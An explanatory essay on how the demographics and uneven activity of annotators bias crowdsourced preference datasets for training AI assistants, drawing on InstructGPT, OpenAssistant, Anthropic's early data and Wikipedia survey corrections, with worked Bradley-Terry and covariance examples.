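# How annotator demographics and uneven contribution bias crowdsourced preference datasets, and what has been tried against it

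## How preference data is collected and where a contributor's values enter it

A preference dataset records people's judgements about which of two or more AI answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat assistants use these datasets to train language models to give answers people like, because nobody has managed to write these preferences down as rules. The people who rank, rate or label the answers are called annotators. Some projects pay their annotators, and others rely on volunteers, who may also write the prompts and answers. Anyone who does any of this work is a contributor, and together they form the contributor pool. If the pool differs from the people the assistant will serve, or if a few contributors supply much of the data, the assistant may favour some people's tastes over others'.

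*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method, illustrates differences of style with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting. If an annotator picks the warm answer, the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

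As Lambert points out, "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both answers are right or both are wrong. The record therefore does not mark the warm answer as correct. Both answers here contain sensible advice, and which is better depends a good deal on the reader. Someone who finds sympathy from a machine grating will sincerely prefer the blunt one.

### From comparisons to an assistant

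Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such records to change the assistant's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of RLHF for InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3.

1. Example answers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers of the kind they thought a good assistant should give. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
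2. The reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, so as to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. Training against the reward model. The assistant produced answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

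In the third step, the reward model scored new answers in place of the contractors. This gives a small group a lot of influence over the final model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, and many teams have language models do some or all of the judging. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest assistants is unknown. Developers who use human comparisons still do mostly the same calculations with them.

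### What the reward model fits

That arithmetic is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the warm answer has a score of 2 and the blunt one has a score of 1, the probability that a judge prefers the warm answer is 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

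Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. It does so by reducing a loss, which for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, a record in which the annotator chose the warm answer costs 0.31, and one in which the annotator chose the blunt answer costs 1.31. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the total as a sum over the dataset:

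loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The standard loss has one term for each comparison, regardless of who made it, so annotators who make more comparisons have more influence on the scores. This can change which answer wins. In ten comparisons of the warm and the blunt answer, one annotator might make eight and pick the blunt answer every time, while two others make one each and pick the warm answer. The best-fitting scores would then put the blunt answer ahead by ln(8/2), about 1.39, which is a predicted 80% preference for bluntness. If each person had one vote instead, the warm answer would lead by ln(2/1), about 0.69, or 67%.

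Developers can choose which unit gets equal weight in training, and OpenAI switched from pairs to prompts to reduce overfitting. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together as separate records, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely, so they averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt. Lambert notes that this also stops prompts with many answers from dominating. However, an annotator who ranks a thousand prompts still carries a thousand times the weight of an annotator who ranks one.

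Halpern and colleagues define the probability in the formula as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the target population, the people whose preferences the dataset is meant to represent, prefers A to B. They also describe the assumption that makes the usual practice look harmless, which is that annotators are interchangeable and that when two of them disagree, at least one has made a noisy observation of a truth they share. If people want different things, giving each answer a single score settles a disagreement between them, much as a voting rule does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score also depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss. In a volunteer project, the sample depends on who chooses to take part and how much each person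 contributes.

### Prompts, candidate answers and choices

Contributors' values enter a preference dataset most obviously when they rank answers, but they can also enter earlier, through the prompts and the answers themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which volunteers wrote the prompts and most of the answers, and also ranked the answers. InstructGPT split this work among different groups, which makes the three contributions easier to distinguish.

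The prompts people write determine which topics a preference dataset covers. If nobody asks how to care for an ageing parent, the dataset records no disagreement about it, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts. InstructGPT's first prompts came from its contractors. Most later ones came from OpenAI's customers, who therefore influenced what the contractors ranked answers about, even if they never ranked any themselves. For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waitlist. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the waitlist's first members were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Over 96% of the resulting data was in English.

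The choice of candidate answers limits which preferences an annotator can express. If both answers are warm, the data won't record an annotator's preference for bluntness. InstructGPT's candidates came from OpenAI's models, mostly versions trained to imitate the contractors' answers, so the contractors' idea of a good answer shaped the candidates before anyone ranked them. OpenAssistant's reward models learned from rankings of answers that people had written.

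The set of candidate answers can affect the result even when nobody's opinion changes. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to assign any score to any answer, Bradley-Terry training orders the answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random member of the population prefers it to a random candidate answer.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, and 40% prefer the blunt one. With only these two answers, the warm one wins. Now a contributor adds a clumsier paraphrase of the blunt answer, which everybody ranks just below the original, and each answer is scored by its average win rate against the other two. The warm answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so it scores 60%. The blunt answer beats the warm one 40% of the time and its own paraphrase 100% of the time, so it scores 70%.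 The blunt answer now ranks first, though no one has changed their mind about the original two. Real reward models have sparse data and less freedom, so the effect probably won't appear in exactly this form. Still, Halpern and colleagues treat sensitivity to near-duplicates as a practical concern, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. A prolific human writer who favours one way of answering could plausibly have a similar effect.

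Contributors' values enter directly when they choose which answer they prefer, though other people's values usually influence the choice too. InstructGPT's contractors judged answers on behalf of customers whose circumstances they could not see. They also worked from detailed instructions and took hard cases to the researchers in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences among those the model learned.

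One person can influence the data through prompts, answers and rankings. A volunteer who loves tabletop games may write prompts about them, answer other people's prompts in the style of a game master, and rank answers in that style highly. Counting only the rankings would understate this volunteer's influence.

### Two biases, and how they differ from error

A preference dataset can misrepresent its target population in two ways. Composition bias is the error that arises when the annotator pool's mix of people differs from the target population's. Contribution-frequency bias is the error that arises when people who contribute more hold different preferences from people who contribute less. Suppose the target population is split evenly between people who prefer blunt answers and people who prefer warm ones, and the pool has 100 annotators.

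- Composition bias: 80 of the annotators love blunt answers and 20 love warm ones. Each judges one pair.
- Contribution-frequency bias: 50 love blunt answers and 50 love warm ones. Each lover of bluntness judges four pairs, and each lover of warmth judges one.

In both cases 80% of the recorded choices favour the blunt answer, so a reward model would learn the same lead of 1.39 from either dataset. Only a record of who made each judgement would distinguish the two. Giving each annotator equal weight restores the even split in the second case but changes nothing in the first, where the weights are already equal. Under the definition, heavy contribution is not in itself a bias, because the most active annotators' extra work would not tilt the result if they were divided in the same way as everyone else.

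Kilcher and colleagues warn that the demographic profile of OpenAssistant's annotators may influence the dataset and, separately, that the values of more engaged users are likely to be over-represented. A project can easily have both problems, for instance if enthusiasts are more likely both to join and to stay.

None of the 100 annotators in the example made a mistake, so neither bias is a matter of carelessness. In *Position*, a paper on disagreement among annotators, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish annotation error from human label variation. Error covers sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults, and better training or clearer guidelines can reduce it. Variation is sincere disagreement, which training should not remove. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the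 examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Xu and colleagues concede that error and variation are hard to tell apart in practice. It is harder still when only one person has judged each pair, as was true of most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

Passing the usual quality checks therefore does little to rule out either bias. High agreement among annotators may mean that they are careful, or that they resemble one another. Ouyang and colleagues also hired new labelers who had supplied no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did, which is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of particular individuals. But the new labelers came from the same vendors, so the result is much weaker evidence about populations that those vendors do not reach.

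Whether a dataset is biased depends on its target population. A pool of only programmers could represent the users of a coding tool quite well but the general public badly. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which the researcher defines the target population before recruiting anyone. The right target population for a general-purpose assistant is contentious. Ouyang and colleagues list as candidates the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the people who use those products, and the wider public whom it may affect. They do not claim that their own contractors or customers were the right source of preferences. They also suggest that developers may want to give more weight to a minority group's judgements of text that mainly affects that group. Even a pool that exactly mirrored the general population would then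 fall short of the target.

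## Who volunteers, and how well their demographics are known

OpenAssistant collected data for a general-purpose assistant from anyone who came to its website and was willing to work without pay. The result was a self-selected pool of people who had heard of the project, found it interesting enough to try, and stayed long enough to finish a task. The main evidence of who these volunteers were, and so of how far they differed from a target population, is a survey that about 2% of them answered.

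### How volunteers built the dataset

Each conversation in the dataset is a tree whose root is one volunteer's opening prompt. Other volunteers reply to it in the role of the assistant, further volunteers respond to those replies in the role of the user, and the tree branches wherever a message has more than one reply. Kilcher and colleagues split the work into small tasks so that even volunteers who soon lost interest would add something usable. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted toward what the project needed most at the time.

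1. Writing prompts. This was so popular that the project had more prompts than it could use, and a lottery decided which of them would grow into conversations.
2. Replying as the assistant. This took the most effort and often some outside research, though many volunteers reported enjoying it most.
3. Replying as the user. Here the organisers wanted variety more than polish. A volunteer might ask for clarification, pose a follow-up question or change the subject.
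4. Labelling messages. Volunteers flagged spam and breaches of the guidelines, and scored messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, humour and politeness.
5. Ranking replies. Volunteers put two or more replies to the same message in order of preference.

The organisers changed the settings during the project. In the published settings, a message could receive two replies, the target size for a tree was nine messages, and each reply needed three rankings, which the organisers then merged into a single ranking.

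More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The full dataset has 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, including 8,576 messages written by language models. Of its 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78%) consist of a single prompt that was still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 trees are complete, and they hold 92,365 messages. Kilcher and colleagues recommend the completed trees for most purposes, so someone who only wrote prompts may well have contributed nothing to the data that developers train on. The people who shaped that data may number considerably fewer than 13,500, and their demographics may differ from those of the other volunteers.

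The site's scoring also gave volunteers who cared about points a reason to write what the existing volunteers liked. It awarded points for each task and displayed daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Much of the credit for a message came later and depended on other volunteers' reactions. A reply earned more if they ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if they voted it down. This could make an initial skew in the pool persist, because people with other tastes would earn less and perhaps leave sooner, but this is a conjecture that Kilcher and colleagues did not test.

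Some of the text may not express the volunteers' values at all. ChatGPT was already in wide use during the collection, which made it tempting to paste in its answers. The organisers banned users they caught doing so, deleted their contributions, and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that some generated text probably got through. Where it did, it brought the preferences of OpenAI's annotators into a dataset that was meant to be independent of the large companies.

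### How publicity shaped the pool

The mix of languages is the clearest evidence of how people found the project. The documentation OpenAssistant published with the dataset lists 71,956 messages in English (45% of the total) and 43,061 in Spanish (27%). Russian is third with under 6%, and Chinese has about 3%. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English share to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source programmers, and the Spanish share to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. In their acknowledgements, they thank Carlos Santana for promoting the platform widely to Spanish speakers.

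The smaller languages fit the same explanation. Volunteers wrote more messages in Basque (947) than in Arabic (666), although far more people speak Arabic, and more in Catalan (2,260) than in either Korean or Japanese. The Spanish publicity probably also reached people who speak Basque or Catalan at home. Kilcher and colleagues compared the growth of the project's Discord chat server with when YouTube videos about OpenAssistant appeared, and concluded that particular media events had influenced the project's development.

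The 35 languages should not be treated as 35 representative samples. Twenty-two of them have fewer than 1,000 messages each and together make up about 5% of the dataset. One or two people could have written all 82 Bengali messages. Spanish accounts for 27% of messages, but this does not imply that 27% of the volunteers spoke it.

A second language may also add less variety than hoped. Someone who follows machine-learning news in Spanish may well resemble someone who follows it in English more than either resembles their own neighbours. The publicity drew volunteers from more places but still selected for an interest in machine learning. If a popular cookery channel had promoted the project instead, the language counts might have been the same, but the volunteers could have been quite different.

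### What 270 answers can establish

Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's contributors through an online form announced on the project's Discord channel, and 270 people responded. They report that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26. The respondents varied much more in their education, their familiarity with AI and their reasons for taking part. For 111 of them (41%), OpenAssistant was the first community project they had contributed to.

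Kilcher and colleagues report the 89.1% as a fact about "the annotators", but it describes only the respondents. It also can't be a share of all 270 respondents, since 240 men would be 88.9% and 241 would be 89.3%. Perhaps the percentage leaves out people who declined to answer, or comes from a slightly earlier count. The discrepancy is trivial, but it leaves uncertain exactly how many people the figure is based on.

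Had the 270 been a random sample of the volunteers, the margin of error would be easy to calculate. At the usual 95% level it is

1.96 × √(0.891 × 0.109 / 270) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points either way, which gives a range of about 85% to 93%. This calculation covers only the luck of the draw, however, and there was no draw. A volunteer had to be on Discord, see the announcement, and feel like filling in a form. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours people who were active around the time of the announcement, and that active contributors were likelier to respond.

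Of the 270 respondents, 81% strongly agreed that they were glad to have contributed, another 14% agreed, and only four disagreed. Satisfaction may look this high partly because of who is missing from the survey, since people who tried a couple of tasks, got bored and left would have been unlikely to see the form. The project may also have been very pleasant to work on.

The error in the 89.1% male share depends on how much likelier men were to respond than everyone else. The raw odds are 89.1 to 10.9, or about 8.2 to 1. If men responded at twice the rate of others, the true odds would be half that, and about 80% of the volunteers would be men. At three times the rate, the share would be 73%. If the others responded at twice the rate of men, it would be 94%. For the pool to have been evenly split, men would have had to respond at about eight times the rate of everyone else, which is hard to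 believe. It is reasonable to conclude that the volunteers were mostly men, but the 89.1% figure could be off by more than five points.

The median age is harder to test this way, because it depends on how response rates varied across all ages. If older volunteers were less likely to use Discord, the true median would be above 26.

Active contributors supplied more of the judgements, so a survey that over-represents them may describe the source of the data better than a perfect headcount would, but only if people answered the survey roughly in proportion to the work they did. Activity on Discord is a poor measure of that work, because someone could rank thousands of replies without ever joining the server, or chat there often and rank none.

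According to its documentation, the published OpenAssistant dataset includes an identifier for each message's author, so anyone can count how much each person wrote, but it doesn't record the author's age or gender. It gives labels as average scores, with the number of people who gave them, and rankings as a single position for each reply. An outside researcher therefore can't tell from these records whether men ranked more replies than women did, or how the ranking would change if each annotator counted equally. Xu and colleagues call on the makers of preference datasets to release every annotator's judgements separately. They point to HelpSteer2, whose makers first published only average scores and later added the individual annotations.

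### Correcting a self-selected survey

Researchers have had the same trouble with Wikipedia, which also depends on volunteers. In autumn 2008, the Wikimedia Foundation and the United Nations University at Maastricht put a notice on every Wikipedia page inviting people to fill in a survey, and 179,192 readers and editors did. The results suggested that fewer than 13% of Wikipedia's contributors were women. The press reported the figure widely, and the Foundation set out to raise the share to 25%.

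Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, estimated how much of that gap came from women being less likely to answer the survey. The survey was very large by OpenAssistant's standards, but its respondents were only about 0.4% of the site's visitors in that period. Native Russian speakers made up 24.3% of respondents, while the Russian Wikipedia had 2.5% of the global readership, and neither the survey's organisers nor Hill and Shaw could explain the discrepancy.

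The survey had gone to readers as well as editors, and a better source on readers existed. Within two months of it, the Pew Research Center had asked about Wikipedia use in a nationally representative telephone survey of American adults. Women made up 49.0% of American adult readers in Pew's survey, but only 39.9% of the American readers who answered the notice on Wikipedia. Since both surveys covered nearly the same group at nearly the same time, the difference could be used to estimate who had been reluctant to answer.

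The correction has two steps.

1. Estimate each person's chance of answering. Hill and Shaw combined the American adults from both surveys and fitted a model of the probability that a reader with given characteristics would respond to the notice. The characteristics were age, gender, education, and whether the person was married, a parent, an immigrant or a student. This estimated probability is a propensity score.
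2. Weight each respondent by one divided by that probability. If one person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering and another had a 1 in 2,000 chance, the second counts for twice as much, since they stand in for twice as many people like them who stayed silent.

In the fitted model, being a woman multiplied the odds of answering by about 0.73, all else equal, and being a parent had nearly the same effect. Ten extra years of age multiplied the odds by about 0.67. When Hill and Shaw applied the weights to the editors, the share of women rose from 17.8% to 22.7% among American adult editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% among editors worldwide. The changes were larger for parents, whose share rose from 14.4% to 25.3%, and for students, whose share fell from 47.7% to 40.3%.

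The raw survey therefore made Wikipedia's editors appear to be at an earlier stage of life, and more often male, than they probably were. Even after the correction, five out of six editors were men.

The result depends on two assumptions that Hill and Shaw say their data cannot test. The first is that the seven shared characteristics capture everything relevant about who answers, though they leave out enthusiasm for Wikipedia, for instance. The second is that whatever discouraged women readers from answering also discouraged women editors to the same degree and, for the worldwide figure, did so in every country. Women who kept editing despite the obstacles might have been especially motivated, and so more willing than male editors to respond, in which case the original figure could even have been too high. Hill and Shaw think this risk is smaller because the survey also counted people who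 had given up editing, but they do not rule it out. An American reference sample also cannot correct everything, such as the surplus of Russian speakers.

If the worldwide correction for Wikipedia applied in the same proportion to OpenAssistant's volunteers, with everyone who did not identify as male counted as one group, the male share would fall from 89.1% to about 86%. I would not put much weight on that number, because a form on a Discord channel selects people differently from a notice on every page of Wikipedia.

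A Wikipedia-style correction would also need the same survey to include a second group whose true make-up is known from another source, but OpenAssistant surveyed only its own community. Every other Wikipedia survey that Hill and Shaw knew of had the same limitation, because those surveys had gone only to editors. They advise online projects to give all visitors the same questionnaire, since market-research firms can often supply visitor demographics. A project with user accounts could also contact a random sample of its users and follow up with those who do not reply.

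### How paid pools compare

Developers who pay their annotators decide whom to hire, so they have more control over the pool and can more easily find out who is in it. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed what five large developers had disclosed about the human judgements behind their models. The table compares some of those paid pools, using Chalkidis's figures, with the two volunteer projects.

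| Pool | Recruitment | Size | Known demographics | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Unpaid volunteers, drawn by publicity | Over 13,500 | 89.1% male, median age 26, from 270 answers | Who the other 98% were, and how demographics relate to the amount of work |
| Wikipedia editors (2008) | Unpaid volunteers | Roughly 875,000 who had ever edited, as the response rate implies | 12.7% women, or 16.1% after correction | Whether editors and readers had the same reasons for not answering |
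| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, whom OpenAI screened | About 40 | Roughly even split of men and women; 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American; 75% under 35; 90% with a degree | How far the screening narrowed the range of opinion |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, later also Upwork | 30 to 40 in the early paid projects generally | Roughly even split of men and women; 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or under; over 70% with a degree | Whether the most prolific workers judged differently from the rest |
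| Meta's Llama 2 (2023) | Annotators who passed several tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nearly everything about the people behind 1.4 million comparisons |

The paid pools look far more balanced by gender than OpenAssistant's, but they were tiny. In a pool of 40, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have two members, who could hardly represent the range of opinion within it. The paid annotators were also still mostly young or middle-aged and highly educated.

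The hiring criteria could also select for opinions. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT partly on how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content agreed with the researchers' own. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the instructions, but it also tends to exclude people who understand them and have different preferences. Agreement among annotators chosen this way is therefore partly a result of the screening.

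Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to get more diverse data. But it selected the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk. If prolific workers have different preferences, this introduces a bias before anyone judges an answer, so paying workers may sometimes just move the problem of uneven contribution into hiring.

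### What developers disclose about their annotators

For later commercial models, outsiders often don't have even a poor survey of the annotators. Chalkidis searched the public documents on six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. The documents on InstructGPT and on Anthropic's 2022 data covered this in some detail, with demographics, but the information quickly became sparse in later documents.

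- OpenAI gave no further information on the matter for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5.
- Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4 explain that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers, without describing who they are.
- Google wrote of Gemini that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". Chalkidis could not tell whether these included the collection of preferences.
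- Meta described tests of reading, writing and judgement on sensitive topics for Llama 2, but possibly only for the people who wrote example answers. Its later documents add nothing on the subject.
- The documents on Gemma and Qwen left the question unanswered.

Xu and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that major developers virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The claim seems right about backgrounds, at least for the models Chalkidis covered, but it is slightly too strong about training, given Meta's account of its tests in 2023. The survey was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't cover documents developers have published since.

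Chalkidis suggests that developers may not describe their annotators because of commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and other new capabilities, or having nothing new to report about how they collect human feedback. Another reason is that models now generate much of the training data. Meta and Alibaba have acknowledged that most of theirs is synthetic, and some recent documents do not mention how the developer used human judgements, if it used any. A developer that does not describe its annotators could therefore have used few of them or many. Chalkidis also cites journalists' reports, from 2023 onwards, of companies outsourcing this kind of work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. Developers do not acknowledge work on that scale in their documents, so outsiders do not know how it affects the mix of annotators.

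## When a few people supply much of the data

Some contributors do far more work than others, so knowing who joined a project is not enough to know whose preferences its dataset records. Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the OpenAssistant dataset, and they advise anyone assessing its biases to take this into account. They plot the distribution of contributions among users but do not state the power users' share.

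The published totals give only averages. The 13,500 volunteers completed 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each, and wrote 152,867 messages, or about 11 each. If the power users did many times the average, most volunteers must have done well below it. Some very high counts may reflect automation rather than enthusiasm, since Kilcher and colleagues concede that some users may have entered data automatically.

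### How OpenAssistant rewarded volume

Open Assistant set out to encourage heavy contribution. In an early plan, it promised a leaderboard of the most active users to motivate the community, and free merchandise for the top contributors. The finished website had points and leaderboards, as well as levels that rose with a volunteer's points and identified veterans. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that the system could later give some volunteers preferential access to more engaging tasks. If this access went to people at higher levels, the heaviest contributors would also have had more say over what they worked on.

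Points depended on both the volume of work and other volunteers' votes, and a reply in the role of the assistant earned more than a prompt. The people at the top of the leaderboard would therefore tend to be those who did a lot of work that other volunteers liked. The organisers had good reason to encourage them, because the work was unpaid and every finished conversation needed several rounds of replies, checks and rankings.

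The site's published settings allowed each person at most eight unfinished tasks from the previous five minutes. This would stop people from hoarding tasks, but the settings include no limit on anyone's total, so a volunteer who finished each task promptly could continue indefinitely.

### What outsiders can count

Outside researchers could use the author identifiers in OpenAssistant's published data to calculate what share of the text the most prolific writers supplied, though nobody seems to have published the figure. They could also use the ranks to check whether prolific writers' replies were usually ranked above other people's.

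The judgements carry no such identifiers, so someone who ranked thousands of replies but wrote nothing does not appear in the data as a contributor. Yet concentration among rankers matters more for a reward model than concentration among writers, because the model learns from the rankings.

Other preference datasets often have similar gaps. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write that the data available for analysis often includes timestamps, while rater identifiers "may be available, but not reliably".

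### When uneven contribution shifts the average

A dataset can be very uneven without being biased. Suppose that a group of people compare answers in two styles, A and B. Let n be the number of comparisons a person makes, and v the share of them in which that person chooses A. The dataset counts every comparison equally, so its average is the total number of choices for A divided by the total number of comparisons. Dividing both totals by the number of people gives

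average over comparisons = mean(n × v) / mean(n)

where each mean is taken over people. The covariance of n and v measures whether people with a high n also tend to have a high v:

Cov(n, v) = mean(n × v) − mean(n) × mean(v)

Substituting this into the first equation, and subtracting mean(v), the average over people, leaves

average over comparisons − average over people = Cov(n, v) / mean(n)

Uneven contribution therefore shifts the average only if annotators' activity is correlated with their preferences. Otherwise, the covariance is zero and the two averages agree, however much of the work a few people do.

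An invented example shows how large the shift can be. Fifty people make 1,000 comparisons each and prefer style A 80% of the time. Another 950 people make 20 comparisons each and prefer it 50% of the time.

- The average person prefers A 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 50% = 51.5% of the time.
- The dataset contains 50,000 comparisons from the heavy contributors and 19,000 from everyone else. Of these 69,000, 40,000 + 9,500 = 49,500 favour A, which is 71.7%.
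- The covariance is 49.5 − 69 × 0.515 = 13.965. Dividing by the mean of 69 comparisons gives 0.202, which matches the gap of 20.2 percentage points.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to this data would give A a clear lead of 0.93. If each person counted equally, the lead would be only 0.06, which is nearly a tie.

If the heavy contributors preferred A only 55% of the time, the gap would shrink to 3.4 points. If they preferred it 50% of the time, like everyone else, there would be no gap, even though 5% of the people would still supply 72% of the comparisons.

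### The effective number of contributors

A headcount of 1,000 makes the pool in this example sound broader than it is. The effective number of contributors is the number of equally active people who would spread influence as widely as the actual pool does:

effective number = (sum of n)² / (sum of n²)

Here it is 69,000² / 50,380,000, or about 95. If all 1,000 people had made 69 comparisons each, it would have been 1,000.

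A low effective number makes the average depend heavily on a few individuals, even when activity and preference are unrelated in the wider population. If 25 of the 50 heavy contributors always choose A, the other 25 always choose B, and everyone else is evenly divided, the dataset splits 50–50. If the project had happened to attract 30 heavy contributors who always choose A and 20 who always choose B, A's share of the dataset would have been 57.2%, but the average person's preference for A would have been only 50.5%. A chance difference of five volunteers can therefore look like a real difference in public taste.

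The effective number also limits how large the bias can be. The covariance identity can be rewritten as

gap = r × sd(v) × √(N / effective number − 1)

where r is the correlation between activity and preference, sd(v) is the standard deviation of people's preferences, and N is the actual number of people. In the example, r is 1, because every heavy contributor has one preference and everyone else has the other. The standard deviation is about 0.065 and the square root is about 3.1, which again gives 0.202. This is a worst case for a pool with that much inequality and disagreement. If r were 0.2, the gap would be only 4 points.

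Concentration figures alone therefore cannot show that a dataset is biased, since they provide only the last factor. The spread of preferences matters too. Nearly everyone will agree on whether an answer is in the right language, for example, so it makes little difference who judges it.

### How merging rankings can widen the gap

Three volunteers ranked each set of replies, so a power user had at most one of the three votes on any set. This limits one person's influence on a particular reply, but a power user can still vote on thousands of sets.

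Kilcher and colleagues merged the three rankings with a variant of Tideman's voting method, which counts how many volunteers preferred each reply to each of its rivals. It then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. With only two replies, which the published settings allowed, this amounts to a majority vote.

Majority votes exaggerate a lead. If each of three independent votes goes to A with probability p, A wins the majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). In the invented example, A wins 71.7% of the individual comparisons but would win about 81% of the majority votes. If everyone were equally active, A's share would rise from 51.5% to 52%. Merging votes this way would widen the gap between the uneven pool and the even one from 20 points to about 28. Real votes are not fully independent, because some replies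 are plainly better than others, so the widening in OpenAssistant's data could be larger or smaller.

### How uneven contribution is in practice

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early preference data. The researchers had invited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to talk to their models and choose between answers. They then reviewed these prolific workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a list of selected workers for the rest of the project.

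If 20 people did 80% of the work in equal shares, each would supply 4%, and the effective number of workers could be at most 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31, no matter how many others did the rest. Any inequality among the 20 would lower that limit. The figures of 20 people and 80% describe the stage at which Anthropic chose its workers, so the final datasets may have been more or less concentrated. Bai and colleagues weighted all the comparisons they kept equally, so a worker's influence grew in proportion to their output.

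How annotators are paid can affect who contributes the most. Bai and colleagues also hired people on Upwork, where paying by the hour was easy. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the datasets. Payment per task, like a leaderboard, favours people who work quickly, and those people may prefer different answers from people who take their time.

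Contributions can also be uneven in a larger paid pool. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged answers according to their own opinions. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, but a long tail completed many more.

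The most detailed figures for volunteers come from *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), which asked Icelandic speakers to label blog comments for qualities such as toxicity, sarcasm and sympathy, rather than to state preferences. The volunteers were unpaid, apart from a prize for one participant drawn at random, and the website showed their progress and awarded badges. The 170 annotators made 113.7 annotations each on average, but the median was 27.5. The less active half therefore made at most 27.5 each, so the more active half supplied at least 88% of the 19,301 annotations.

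The pool was almost evenly split between men (47.6%) and women (49.4%), but Friðriksdóttir and colleagues do not report how many annotations each group contributed. Because individual contributions were so uneven, most of the judgements could still have come from men, or from women.

The Icelandic project also shows that concentration can vary within a dataset, which a single figure for the whole dataset would hide. The project had 25 tasks, and participation fell for those later in the sequence. Volunteers annotated 981 comments for toxicity but only 342 for contempt. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues warn of possible annotator bias in the tasks with fewer annotations and suggest presenting the tasks in random order. They had also advertised the project as a way to combat hate speech, which probably attracted more work on that subject.

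A few people often contribute most of the data in crowdsourced projects. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) cites Nielsen's 90-9-1 rule of thumb, in which 90% of users only observe, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% account for most of the contributions. It also cites a study by Sarasua and colleagues, which found that very few editors contributed most of the content in Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database that accompanies Wikipedia. The rule's percentages don't apply directly to OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers, because that total excludes people who only looked at the site. Among people who contribute at all, the rule implies that about one in ten supplies most of the work.

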